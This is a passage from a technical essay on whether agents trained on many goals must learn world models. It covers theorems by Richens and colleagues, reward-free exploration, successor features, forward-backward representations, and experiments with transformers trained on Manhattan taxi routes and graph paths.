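where $m$ and $k$ count the policies and functions that are not mixtures of the others. A world with six states and two actions has 60 free transition probabilities. If the model has to serve two suitably different policies, each new function lowers the bound by 12, and at six functions it reaches zero, which leaves only the true model. With one policy the bound never falls below 36, because no number of functions can reveal what the untaken actions do.

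So $k$ can differ from the number of goals. Halving the reward at X technically creates a new goal, but its values are half the old ones, so they rule out no further models. A single goal can also contribute several functions, because the planner's estimates change before they reach their final values.

A small model can benefit from leaving things out. Grimm and colleagues limited the capacity of their models in three simple environments, including a grid of four rooms and a cart that has to balance a pole. Models trained for value equivalence generally produced better policies than models trained to predict the next state as accurately as possible, especially under the tightest limits. They also see this principle in DeepMind's MuZero, which has a built-in tree search but learns its own model of each game. They suggest that MuZero may have outperformed similar systems because its model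 has to work for many policies and functions.

A model can be worth learning even for a single goal, though a single goal doesn't force an agent to learn a full one. Young, Ramesh and colleagues (2023) prove this benefit for deterministic worlds with a fixed reward in *The Benefits of Model-Based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. A learner can use its data to rule out value functions directly, or it can rule out models and then keep only the value functions that belong to the remaining models. The second method never leaves more candidate value functions than the first, and sometimes leaves fewer. The advantage disappears if any action in any state could lead anywhere, because one observed transition then gives no information about the others.

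Another test used a 3 × 3 grid where the walls moved but the goal stayed in one corner. For the test layouts, one training set contained only the steps along the path to the goal. A standard model-free learner trained on this set usually chose wrongly in at least one cell. The same learner succeeded when it trained on experience generated by a learned model, because the model had learned how walls work from other layouts.

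### The cost of preparing for any reward

Learning enough about the world to pursue many goals also takes more data. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that explores a world without any rewards. The agent receives a reward function only after exploring, and must then produce a nearly optimal policy without collecting more data.

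The algorithm explores by varying its own goals. For each state and each step of the episode, it gives a reward only for being in that state at that step, and learns policies for getting there. It can ignore states that no policy reaches with appreciable probability. It then runs policies chosen at random from those it has learned, counts where each action leads, and uses the counts as a model. Once a real reward function is given, any standard planning method can use this model to find a policy.

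Preparing for any possible reward takes about $S^2A$ episodes in a world with $S$ states and $A$ actions, leaving aside the factors for episode length and accuracy. Learning to pursue one known reward takes about $SA$, so in a world of 100 states, preparing for any reward takes roughly 100 times as many episodes. Intuitively, this is because a single known reward requires only one stored value for each action in each state, whereas an unknown reward requires the probability of every possible next state for each of those actions.

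Jin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the extra factor of $S$. They construct a junction where each action leads to one of $2n$ end states with nearly equal probabilities. A reward function assigns a reward to each end state, and an action that is slightly better under one reward function is slightly worse under another. To choose well under exponentially many reward functions, the learner must know all the probabilities for each action, which takes a number of episodes proportional to $nA$. Jin and colleagues then place $n$ such junctions at the ends of a branching tree and add a large reward for visiting one of them. Since that reward could be at any junction, the learner has to study all $n$, so the total is proportional to $n^2A$.

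Few agents have to prepare for every possible reward. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reward-free Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes an algorithm by Zhang and colleagues that handles $N$ reward functions. The number of samples it needs grows as $SA \log N$, so going from ten reward functions to a thousand only triples it. If $N$ is exponential in the number of states $S$, then $\log N$ is proportional to $S$ and the extra factor of $S$ returns. This is consistent with the lower bound, which also relies on exponentially many rewards.

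Structure in the world can remove the penalty. Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, consider worlds in which $d$ features describe every state and action, and the transition probabilities are linear in those features. Their algorithm collects enough data for any reward in a number of episodes proportional to $d^2$, and they prove that learning to maximize even one known reward requires on the order of $d^2$ episodes. In such worlds, collecting enough data for all goals takes about as many episodes as collecting enough for one hard goal.

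### Reading a probability from a choice

A trained agent's behaviour also contains information about its world, and the amount depends on the agent's goals. For an agent with a single reward function, *How much information does an optimal policy contain* gives the amount as $|S|\log_2|A|$ bits, assuming that all possible sets of transition probabilities were equally likely beforehand. In almost every world, each state has exactly one best action, which an optimal policy reveals. With 20 states and five actions, the policy contains about 46 bits of information about the world, while the world has 1,900 free transition probabilities, each a real number.

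The main theorem of *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) is that an agent competent at enough goals reveals all of the world's transition probabilities. The theorem assumes a finite world with fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. The agent is a goal-conditioned policy that always takes the same action given the same history and goal. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching room A and then getting from there to exit X in one step, or a choice between several sequences. The goal's *depth* is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success is at least $1 - \delta$ times the best possible chance, where $\delta$ is its failure rate.

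The maze fits these assumptions if every exit leads back to S and room A's first door leads to X with probability $P$ and to Z otherwise. Someone who wants to find $P$ gives the agent a goal that it can meet in two ways. It can go left on its first move and then reach X at most $k$ times in $m$ tries at the door, or go right on its first move and then reach X more than $k$ times in $m$ tries. The first move commits the agent to one of these alternatives.

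After that move, the agent cannot influence the count. It can always walk back to the door for another try, and each try succeeds with probability $P$, so the number of successes $K$ follows a binomial distribution. The alternatives have probabilities $\Pr(K \le k)$ and $\Pr(K > k)$, and a perfect agent picks the more likely one.

The questioner then repeats the offer with higher and higher values of $k$. Suppose $P = 0.7$ and $m = 10$. At $k = 6$, the chance of at most six successes is 0.35, so the agent goes right. At $k = 7$, the chance of at most seven is 0.62, so it goes left. The agent would switch at $k = 7$ for any $P$ between about 0.65 and 0.74, so the questioner learns that $P$ is in this range without ever trying the door.

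An imperfect agent may flip its choice early or late. If $\delta = 0.5$, it can pick the less likely alternative whenever that alternative is at least half as likely as the other. In the example, its choice could flip from $k = 6$ to $k = 8$. It could not flip at $k = 5$, because "at most five" has a probability of 0.15, less than half the 0.85 probability of "more than five".

Richens and colleagues turn this slack into a general bound. At the flip point $k^*$, the probabilities $\Pr(K \le k^*)$ and $\Pr(K \ge k^*)$ are both at least $(1-\delta)/(2-\delta)$, which is one half for a perfect agent and less for a worse one. Chebyshev's one-sided inequality limits the chance that a random quantity lands $t$ or more standard deviations to one side of its mean to $1/(1+t^2)$. Combining the two gives $t^2 \le 1/(1-\delta)$. The standard deviation of $K$ is $\sqrt{mP(1-P)}$, so the estimate $\hat{P}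 = k^*/m$ is off by at most $\sqrt{P(1-P)/(m(1-\delta))}$. The goal has one sub-goal for the first move and two for each try, so $n = 2m + 1$ and

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P = 0.5$, $\delta = 0$ and $n = 51$, which allows 25 tries, the error bound is $\sqrt{0.5/50} = 0.1$. A perfect agent does better than this, because its choice flips within one success of $mP$, which limits the error to 0.04. If the agent achieves only a quarter of the best possible chance of success ($\delta = 0.75$), the bound doubles to 0.2, but increasing the goal depth $n$ to 201 brings it back to 0.1. An accurate model can therefore be recovered even from a poor agent, if it maintains that fraction on long enough goals.

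Repeating the procedure for every state, action and next state recovers the whole transition function. In a world without chance, where every $P$ is 0 or 1, one try per transition is enough, because any agent with $\delta < 1$ has to avoid an impossible alternative. Rare events are harder to recover. For $P = 0.01$ and $n = 51$, the error bound for a perfect agent is about 0.02, twice the probability, so the theorem does not guarantee that the agent knows the event can happen.

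Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure on a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions, where each action in each state had at most five possible outcomes. Their agents learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps, and the procedure used only the agents' choices. The mean error in the recovered probabilities, over ten agents for each amount of training, was as follows.

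| Maximum goal depth | 500 training steps | 2,000 training steps | 10,000 training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Increasing the depth of the goals beyond about 100 barely reduced the error. The remaining error presumably comes from errors in the agents' own models, which further questions cannot correct. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not cover them, but the procedure still worked because they did well on average. However, Richens and colleagues had built these agents to learn an explicit model and plan with it. The experiment confirms that the procedure can extract a model from an agent's choices, but leaves open whether training on many goals would produce a model in an agent that wasn't designed to learn one.

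### Which goals require the knowledge

The form of the goals matters more than their number. Richens and colleagues prove a second theorem about agents whose goals concern only the next state, such as "be in room A after this move". Such an agent only has to know which action is most likely to work. It chooses left over right whether their chances of success are 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. In the worst case, all actions have identical effects, so any choice is optimal and the choices contain no information about the probabilities. An agent can therefore be perfect at every immediate goal even if no one could recover a world model from its policy.

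Ordinary goal variation often uses goals that are not much more demanding. If the goal is to reach exit Y eventually, with no deadline, an agent that wanders at random will succeed with probability 1 in any finite world where it can get from every state to every other. It can reach X, Z or any other exit the same way, without knowing where the corridors lead. Deadlines or discounting would penalise wandering, but the theorem does not include them. Its proof relies on goals that require the agent to bet on how often something will happen, and few training sets contain such goals.

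*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) shows that simpler bets are enough. The questioner can offer a choice between $r$ successes in a row, with probability $P^r$, and $s$ failures in a row, with probability $(1-P)^s$, instead of counting successes in any order. With $P = 0.7$, a perfect agent prefers three successes (0.343) to one failure (0.3), but prefers one failure to four successes (0.240). These two choices show that $P$ is between about 0.68 and 0.72, and the longest sequence has only nine sub-goals. The number of goals the method needs per transition grows in proportion to their depth, and the error shrinks roughly as $\log n / n$, faster than the $1/\sqrt{n}$ of the original bound.

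These goals are simpler to state but would be harder to learn from reward. At $P = 0.5$, the best possible chance of completing 25 successes or 25 failures in a row is about one in 33 million, so a learner would almost never be rewarded. In the counting version, the more likely alternative always has a chance of at least one half.

Cifuentes also extends the original theorem to agents that randomize. Such an agent can choose its first move by tossing a fair coin, which always gives it at least half the best possible chance of success and reveals nothing about what it knows of the world. The extension therefore requires $\delta$ to be below one half, and its bound is looser. For $P = 0.5$ and 25 tries, the bound on the error rises from 0.1 to about 0.18 for a perfect agent, and from 0.13 to about 0.28 for an agent with $\delta = 0.4$.

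More surprisingly, the result holds even when the agent cannot see the true state, including in a world where all states look the same. This is because the goals still refer to the true states, and wandering randomly is an optimal way to carry out either alternative. The agent needs its knowledge only to choose the first move, and it may complete its goal without being able to tell that it has. This seems to reflect a peculiarity of the goals more than a general fact about agents with limited observations. Cifuentes points out that the result might be false with a time penalty, and that it fails if the goals refer to observations. In a world where everything looks alike, an agent could be optimal at all such goals without knowing any transition probabilities.

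For agents that observe only part of the world, it is more natural to look for a model of what they will observe next. Goyal and Yadav prove in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* that agents optimal at a rich enough class of goals encode such a model. Their proof assumes that the world resets after each episode, so that someone testing the agent can recreate the same history and probe it again.

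A narrower range of goals requires only part of a model, as value equivalence would suggest. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, prove a version of this claim for agents that carry out instructions in ordinary language. These agents need to predict the effects only of actions that serve the instructions. In tabletop robotics tasks, searching with these partial models involved fewer options and earned higher rewards than searching with a full model. According to a matching theorem by Richens and Tom Everitt (2024), agents need more knowledge to handle changed environments than changed goals.

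### A table of answers would also satisfy the theorem

Richens and colleagues present their theorem as an answer to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no explicit representation of it. They conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. This is right if a model means information that someone could recover from the policy. But Brooks objected to explicit representations that an agent consults, and the theorem does not show that the agent has any. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they proved only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

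An agent could meet the theorem's demands without planning. The world in the experiment has 20 × 5 × 20 = 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 25 tries at each, $k$ can usefully run from 0 to 24, which makes 50,000 questions. A table could list the right first move for each question, and another 400 entries could give directions from each state to every other state. An agent that only looked up its moves in this table would perform perfectly on all the goals the proof uses. The questioner would recover an accurate model from it, although the agent had never predicted the result of any action.

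No table could cover every goal that the definition allows, because the number of goals of depth $n$ grows as $2^{2^{n|S||A|}}$ by Cifuentes's count. With two states, two actions and a depth of three, this is $2^{4096}$, a number with more than 1,200 digits. An agent competent at all of these goals would need a compact way to generate its answers.

A compact method need not involve planning either. The 25 answers about one transition all follow from the value of $k$ at which the choice flips, so the agent could store 2,000 flip points instead of 50,000 answers. Dividing a flip point by 25 gives an estimate of $P$, so this agent stores something quite close to a world model. But it chooses by just comparing $k$ with a stored number. Another agent might store $P$ itself and plan, working out the probability of each alternative when it receives the goal and picking the more likely one. Both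 agents would make the same moves.

The flip points stop being useful when a goal combines several transitions, such as passing one unreliable door three times and another twice before some third event happens. There are far too many combinations to store a flip point for each, but an agent that knows the individual probabilities can calculate any of them when it needs to. Training on long goals that recombine familiar steps in unfamiliar ways therefore favors planning more than training on a long list of destinations does. Even then, an agent may store partial results that it can recombine with little computation, and designers have built agents that pursue many goals this way without any search.

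## Serving many goals without planning

The simplest of these designs adds a *goal-conditioned value function* $Q(s, a, g)$ to the goal-conditioned policy, as *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) describes. The function estimates how well action $a$ in state $s$ serves goal $g$. Given a goal, the agent takes the action with the highest value for that goal. If reaching the goal is worth 1 and the discount factor is still 0.9, going left from S in the original maze is worth 0.81 for exits X and Z and 0 for exit Y. Moving the reward from X to Z misled the successor representation, but here it only changes the input $g$.

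### Learning from goals reached by accident

A reward given only at the goal teaches an agent very little at first, because the agent rarely gets there. The usual remedy is to relabel failed runs. If an agent sets out for X and ends up at Y, it earns nothing, but the same run would have succeeded if the goal had been Y. The training procedure changes the goal to Y, recomputes the reward, and updates $Q$ as if the agent had been heading there. This works because the goal doesn't affect where each action takes the agent.

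*Soft Hindsight Experience Replay* (2020) lists several sources for the substitute goal, including the last state of the run and any state met so far in training, and prefers states that came later in the same run. According to *Hindsight Task Relabelling*, substituting goals also produces a curriculum without anyone designing one. The first substitute goals are places that random movement can reach, and later ones lie closer to the real targets. A fixed world thus supplies varied goals with almost no extra effort, since every state the agent visits can serve as a goal.

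The function has to work well for every pair of state and goal, though, and training can make it much better for some pairs than others. *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) compares 13 methods that learn from fixed recordings, testing them on five goals in a large maze. The best method succeeded in 71 per cent of attempts on average, and the next best in 50 per cent. One widely used method, implicit V-learning, always reached the third goal but never the second. No method reached the second goal more than 42 per cent of the time. Goals are especially hard when the recordings contain only pieces of the route, which the agent has to "stitch" together. *Dual Advantage Fields* (2026) reports its clearest gains over other methods on these stitching tasks.

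A function that takes a destination as input can't represent goals like "reach X without passing through A" or "visit A twice, then go to Z". Its stored values also become outdated when a corridor is blocked, as any cached values would.

### Heading for a waypoint

A planner could help an agent reach a distant goal by picking a waypoint on the way, heading for that, and then picking another. *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Myers, Ji and Eysenbach, 2025) studies policies that gain nothing from this help, which it calls *planning invariant*. Such a policy takes the same action toward a far goal as toward a waypoint on the way there. In the maze, an agent has this property at S if it goes left both when told "X" and when told "room A".

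Their construction uses a learned distance $d(s, g)$ from each state to each goal. The distance may differ in the two directions, as it does on a one-way street, but it must obey the triangle inequality

$$d(s, g) \le d(s, w) + d(w, g)$$

for every waypoint $w$. The policy takes whichever action brings the goal closest by this measure. In a deterministic world, Myers and colleagues prove that if such a policy acts optimally for every pair of states less than some distance $c$ apart, it acts optimally for all pairs. The proof works by doubling. A goal up to $2c$ away has a waypoint within reach of the skills the policy already has. The policy acts toward the goal as it would toward the waypoint, so its first move is right. The same argument then extends the range to $4c$, $8c$ and so on.

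The argument requires a policy that is good at short trips everywhere. A policy that moves at random is perfectly planning invariant because it ignores its goal, but it is useless at any distance.

Real networks only approximate the theorem. Myers and colleagues measure the fraction of success, $\eta$, that remains each time the distance doubles. On a simple navigation task, $\eta$ was about 0.8 for a network with the triangle inequality built into its architecture, and about 0.5 for networks that used ordinary straight-line distance between their internal representations. If those rates held over five doublings, to 32 times the original distance, the first network would keep 33 per cent of its success and the others 3 per cent. In a harder test, simulated four-legged robots trained on goals within 10 metres all did worse the further away the goal was.

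The calculation that a planner would do at decision time happens during training instead. This is explicit in the smallest experiment, where Myers and colleagues measured travel times between states, then repeatedly replaced each one with the shortest total through any waypoint until the times stopped changing. They note that this closely resembles Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths. The agent then only has to look up the final times in a table. An observer who saw it choose sensible waypoints on a long trip couldn't tell that it wasn't planning.

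### Does the trainer have to supply many goals?

In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) seem to show that varied goals are unnecessary. They trained agents on a spiral maze and three tasks with a simulated robot arm: putting a lid on a box, moving a block between bins and inserting a peg in a hole. They gave the agents the same difficult final goal in every training episode, and no reward. Random movement never achieved any of the arm tasks in 600,000 episodes of each. The trained agents first succeeded after an average of 3,197 episodes with the lid and 15,895 with the peg. Along the way, they learned to move the hand, then to push objects, then to pick them up. In all four tasks, the single-goal agents did better than agents that practised on a human-designed range of easy, medium and hard goals.

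But the network learned from many more goals than the one it was given to pursue. It used contrastive reinforcement learning, which trains a function to score how likely a state is to follow from an earlier state and action. For each training example, the method takes a state and action from memory, picks a state that came later, and raises that state's score relative to states from elsewhere in memory. The policy then learns to reach goals sampled from memory, much as in relabelling. When Liu and colleagues also restricted the policy's training to the final goal, performance fell.

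So the experiment suggests that learning from a variety of goals helps, but that trainers don't have to command a variety of goals. Commanding the hard goal gave the network better experience to learn from, though Liu and colleagues could not fully explain why. The way the network represented goals also mattered, because the method worked much less well when they replaced the scoring function's two separate representations, one for the state and action and one for the goal, with a single network.

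### Choosing among stored policies

A goal can be a list of prices rather than a destination, as in the gem-collecting task. *Successor features* can handle such goals. *Successor Features Combine Elements of Model-Free and Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lehnert and Littman, 2019) describes them as a generalization of the successor representation. Instead of expected visits to each state, the agent stores the expected amount of each *feature*, such as red gems or blue gems, with later amounts again counting less. The value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $\pi$ is $\psi^{\pi}(s,a) \cdot w$, where $\psi^{\pi}(s,a)$ lists these expected amounts and $w$ lists the price of each feature.

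These values still assume that the agent will go on following the old policy. *Generalized policy improvement* reduces the problem by storing features for a library of policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n$ and choosing

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \, \max_i \; \psi^{\pi_i}(s, a) \cdot w.$$

For each action, the agent estimates how much reward it would collect if it followed each stored policy from then on, and it keeps the highest estimate. *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that the resulting policy does at least as well as every stored policy, provided the estimates are accurate and the transitions haven't changed.

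Two policies are enough to fix the earlier failure in the maze. The features are visits to each exit, and the library contains "left, then first door", learned when the reward was at X, and "left, then second door", learned when it was at Z. The reward is now 10 at Z and 1 at Y. Under the first policy, going left is worth 0 and going right is worth 0.81. Under the second, going left is worth 8.1 and going right is again worth 0.81. The agent takes the larger value for each action, which is 8.1 for left and 0.81 for right, so it goes left. In room A it compares the doors in the same way and picks the second.

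This method fails if the best route switches between policies too often. Suppose a different maze has three forks in a row, leading to eight exits, and the library contains only "always left" and "always right". At the first fork, the agent can evaluate left-left-left, left-right-right, right-left-left and right-right-right, because it chooses one move freely and a stored policy makes the other two. If the exit at left-right-left has a reward of 10 and the one at right-left-left has a reward of 1, the agent finds no reward on either of the left routes it evaluates. It therefore goes right for a reward with a discounted value of 0.729 at the start, and misses one with a value of 7.29. The guarantee still holds, since both stored policies would have earned nothing. A planner with a one-step model would have found the larger reward.

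The agent also can't represent a reward for something its features leave out, whatever weights it puts on them. If the features count gems only by colour, for example, it can't represent a reward for large ones.

Changed dynamics make successor features inaccurate, just as they do the successor representation. *Reward-predictive representations generalize across tasks in reinforcement learning* (Lehnert, Littman and Frank, 2020) gives an example with two small grids that differ in both the rewarded column and the position of a barrier. A description that only treats all squares in the same column as equivalent remains valid across the two grids, but the agent has to learn a new policy with it. For worlds with linear structure, *Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski and Jonsson, 2026) derives a bound on how much generalized policy improvement loses as the new transitions depart from the old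 ones. When the transitions are the same, the bound reduces to the existing guarantees.

### One vector for each reward

*Forward-backward representations* replace the library with a continuous family of policies. Each policy $\pi_z$ has a vector $z$ of $d$ numbers as its label. The agent learns two functions, $F$ and $B$, whose product approximates the expected discounted visits to each state $s'$:

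$$M^{\pi_z}(s, a, s') \approx F(s, a, z)^\top B(s').$$

As with the successor representation, the value of an action under a reward function $r$ is the sum of these visits times the rewards. $F$ doesn't depend on $s'$, so it comes out of the sum:

$$\sum_{s'} M^{\pi_z}(s, a, s')\, r(s') \approx F(s, a, z)^\top \sum_{s'} B(s')\, r(s').$$

If we choose $z = \sum_{s'} B(s')\, r(s')$, the value becomes $F(s, a, z)^\top z$. The policy $\pi_z$ is defined to take the action with the highest value, so the vector that summarizes the reward also determines the policy for it. Given a reward function, the agent computes $z$ once, in practice from a sample of states, and then compares one number per action. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that without this link between rewards and policies, the agent might need a lot of computation to search the representation for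 the right policy.

Training needs no rewards. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) gives the usual objective, which penalises $F$ and $B$ when the visits they predict from one step disagree with the observed next state plus the discounted visits they predict from there. The same consistency condition defines the successor representation, but here it is applied to a family of policies at once.

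In the maze, six dimensions are enough for an exact answer, because $B$ can give each state its own coordinate. The vector $z$ is then the list of rewards. With fewer dimensions, some states have to share coordinates. If $B$ gave X and Z the same vector, a reward at X and an equal reward at Z would produce the same $z$, and the agent would choose the same door for both. The agent will therefore fail at a goal that depends on distinctions the representation has dropped, and the method has no built-in warning for this.

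These agents can now control complicated bodies. *BFM-Zero* (2025) describes one that learns to control a humanoid robot from reward-free simulated experience and unlabelled recordings of movement. Users can then prompt it to follow a given motion or maximize a new reward without further training. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) defines such "behavioral foundation models" as agents that produce approximately optimal policies for many reward functions "without any extra learning or planning". The definition assumes a fixed environment.

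*Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that even there, errors in the estimated values can leave the policy only imitating its training data, and it reports better results from more expressive networks. Objectives that aren't sums of rewards over states, such as spreading visits evenly over a region, need an extension like the one in *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026). A goal with ordered steps, such as "A, then Z, then A again", requires adding a record of progress to the state.

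### Taxi routes through one city

Designers built all these shortcuts deliberately. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied what a general-purpose network learns from many goals in one world. They trained transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, on taxi routes through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives an origin and a destination, followed by turns such as "north" or "south-west", and the network learns to predict the next turn.

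One network learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and a third from random walks. For new pairs of origin and destination, all three produced valid routes at least 96 per cent of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route in 97 per cent of cases.

Vafa and colleagues then forced detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with another legal turn. The table gives the fraction of routes that remained valid and reached the destination.

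| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |

All three networks had to handle destinations all over the same city, so varied destinations alone did not produce a robust navigator. Training on varied routes worked much better. The comparison is imperfect because the random-walk network had 91 million training sequences and the shortest-route network had only 2.9 million. But the network with altered street lengths did no better than the shortest-route network, even though it had 31 million sequences and was as large as the random-walk network. Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in the board game Othello. A network trained on championship games failed as soon as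 they forced unusual moves, while one trained on synthetic games continued to play almost perfectly.

Vafa and colleagues (2024) also tested whether two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination, led each network to accept the same continuations. Even the random-walk network scored only 0.50 out of 1, and a map reconstructed from its routes contained physically impossible streets. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the street map.

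Later work overturned that conclusion for the random-walk network. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the network's internal activity and found a distinct representation for nearly every intersection. They could identify the correct next intersection from these representations and a proposed turn for 89 per cent of the legal moves they tested. They also checked that the network uses the map by editing its activity to represent a position next to the destination. The network then usually made the turn that would have been right from that position.

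The network combines this map with what Beckmann and colleagues call a *goal compass*, an internal signal of the destination's direction. The position signal favours legal turns, and the compass favours turns toward the goal. When the researchers removed the compass, the network still made legal turns but had great trouble reaching distant destinations. Neither mechanism compares whole routes. The network has a good world model, but it navigates largely by following real streets in the direction of the goal. This rule is sensible in Manhattan but would work badly in a maze where the only route begins by leading away from the exit.

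The errors came mostly from the network losing track of its position. It packs thousands of intersections into a small part of its internal space, and on unusually long rides the signal for the current intersection weakens until the signals for others interfere with it. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the correct signal, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent, and success on a severe detour test rose from 63.1 to 71.9 per cent. Their results also cast doubt on the test with two routes to one intersection. The network represented the right position at the end of both routes in all 146 pairs they inspected, including the 94 that failed the test.

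The networks trained on shortest routes did much worse on the same tests. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify the current intersection for only 13 and 17 per cent of intersections, and could predict the next one for 24 and 12 per cent of moves. Both networks still tracked direction, though less accurately. If every training route leads efficiently to its destination, a sense of direction and partial knowledge of the streets seem to be enough.

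### Routes that a network cannot join

A network that has seen every link in a graph may still be unable to combine them into a new path. *ALPINE* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) analyses what a transformer stores about a fixed graph, a set of nodes with one-way links between them. Each training sequence names a source and a target and then gives a path from one to the other. In the paper's simplified transformer, the score for moving to node $k$ is the sum of two stored numbers. One depends on the current node and $k$, the other on the target and $k$. Wang and colleagues prove that training lowers the first number if no training path goes directly from the current node to $k$, and lowers the second if $k$ never follows the source on a training path to that target. The network therefore favours nodes that directly follow the current node on some training path and have appeared on a training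 path to the same target.

Suppose the training paths are a–b–c and c–d–e. The network can get from c to e because d is next to c and was on a training path to e. It can't get from a to e, even though it has seen every link in the route a–b–c–d–e, because the only node next to a is b, which was never on a training path to e.

Wang and colleagues tested full transformers with up to six layers on graphs of 100 to 500 nodes. Accuracy was usually much lower for pairs that required joining segments in this way. They argue that this is because the training objective rewards the network for matching the frequencies in its data, and inferring an extra connection would make the match worse. The value-learning methods described above don't have this problem in principle. Once c has a high value for the goal e, updates can pass that value back to b and then to a, so the obstacle is imitation of recorded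 paths. Wang and colleagues suggest trying other training objectives, and *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) studies one that trains the network to predict several nodes ahead instead of one.

Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, found a case where networks connect distant nodes without seeing the path between them. Their graph is a star, with many branches of equal length extending from a central node. The network memorizes every link individually, in both directions. For 75 per cent of the branches, it also learns to name the first node on the path from the centre, given the node at the far end. It is then tested on the same task for the remaining branches.

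A network that stored the links as a lookup table would have to trace each branch back to the centre, one link at a time. Learning to chain six or ten lookups should be extremely hard when the network is trained only on the final answer, because a nearly correct chain gets no more credit than a completely wrong one. Yet on graphs of up to 50,000 nodes, networks predicted the first node of unseen branches with up to 100 per cent accuracy.

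The networks could do this because of how they had memorized the links. A network represents each node as a vector, and training had moved the vectors for the first and last nodes of each branch close together. To answer, the network only has to find the neighbour of the centre whose vector best matches that of the far end, which replaces a long chain of steps with one comparison. The vectors also became arranged this way when Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained networks on the links alone. When they prevented the vectors from changing, the networks could still memorize links but failed at the path task.

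This result is narrow because the branches of a star never meet, so knowing which branch a node belongs to is enough to find the path. A city offers many routes between the same two points. Noroozizadeh and colleagues do report success on some harder graphs, though. Their result shows that the limit in *ALPINE* is not universal, but it doesn't refute that paper. Wang and colleagues' proof uses fixed vectors for the nodes, which rules out a helpful geometry, but the full transformers in their experiments could adjust their vectors and still did poorly. The two sets of experiments also differ in the graphs, in whether links run both ways and in what a model can learn from the paths, so we can't tell which difference matters most.

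### Why these networks do not refute the theorem

The shortest-route taxi networks reach thousands of destinations with a very poor map. This is consistent with the proof by Richens and colleagues that competence at many goals requires a world model. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) emphasises in its summary that the proof is about agents that come reasonably close to the best possible performance on a rich family of goals with several steps. The taxi networks accept only an origin and a destination, so no one can ask them to pass one corner, return to another and then continue to a third.

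Detours come close to such a request, because they take the taxi somewhere it would not have chosen and require it to continue from there. When Vafa and colleagues replaced half of the turns, the shortest-route networks failed every time, and the theorem guarantees nothing for an agent with a failure rate of 1. *ALPINE*'s networks also fail on many pairs that a competent navigator would handle.

Failure doesn't prove that a network lacks a map, either. The random-walk network has a good map and still makes illegal turns when it loses track of its position. Sufficient competence implies a recoverable model, but the converse is false.

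An agent can also store a complete model in a form that it never uses for planning. Lehnert and Littman show that exact successor representations determine the one-step transitions. If $M$ holds the expected visits under the current policy and $M_a$ holds them for an agent that first takes action $a$, then $M_a = I + \gamma P_a M$, and so

$$P_a = \frac{(M_a - I)\,M^{-1}}{\gamma}.$$

In the maze, the row for "left at S" contains 1 for S, 0.9 for A and 0.81 for X. Subtracting the visit to S and dividing by 0.9 leaves 1 for A and 0.9 for X, which is the row for room A, so left must lead to A. The same calculation on the row for A's second door shows that it leads to Z. The agent that turned away from a reward at Z had therefore stored the links from S to A and from A to Z, but its method of choosing never combined them.

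## Latent learning: storing what no current goal needs

The agent that turned away from a reward at Z had at least recorded where room A's second door leads, although that fact had not yet been useful for any goal. Psychologists call this *latent learning*, which means learning something that doesn't help with the present task but may help with a later one. A model can help with a new goal only if it already includes the facts the goal depends on. Rats seem to store such facts before they need them, but neural networks often either don't store them or store them in a form they can't use.

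### Rats in a maze without food

In 1929 Hugh Blodgett ran hungry rats through a maze. Some found food at the end from the first day. Others found the food box empty until the third or seventh day. Before then, they entered nearly as many blind alleys as at the start. Soon after they first found food, their errors dropped sharply.

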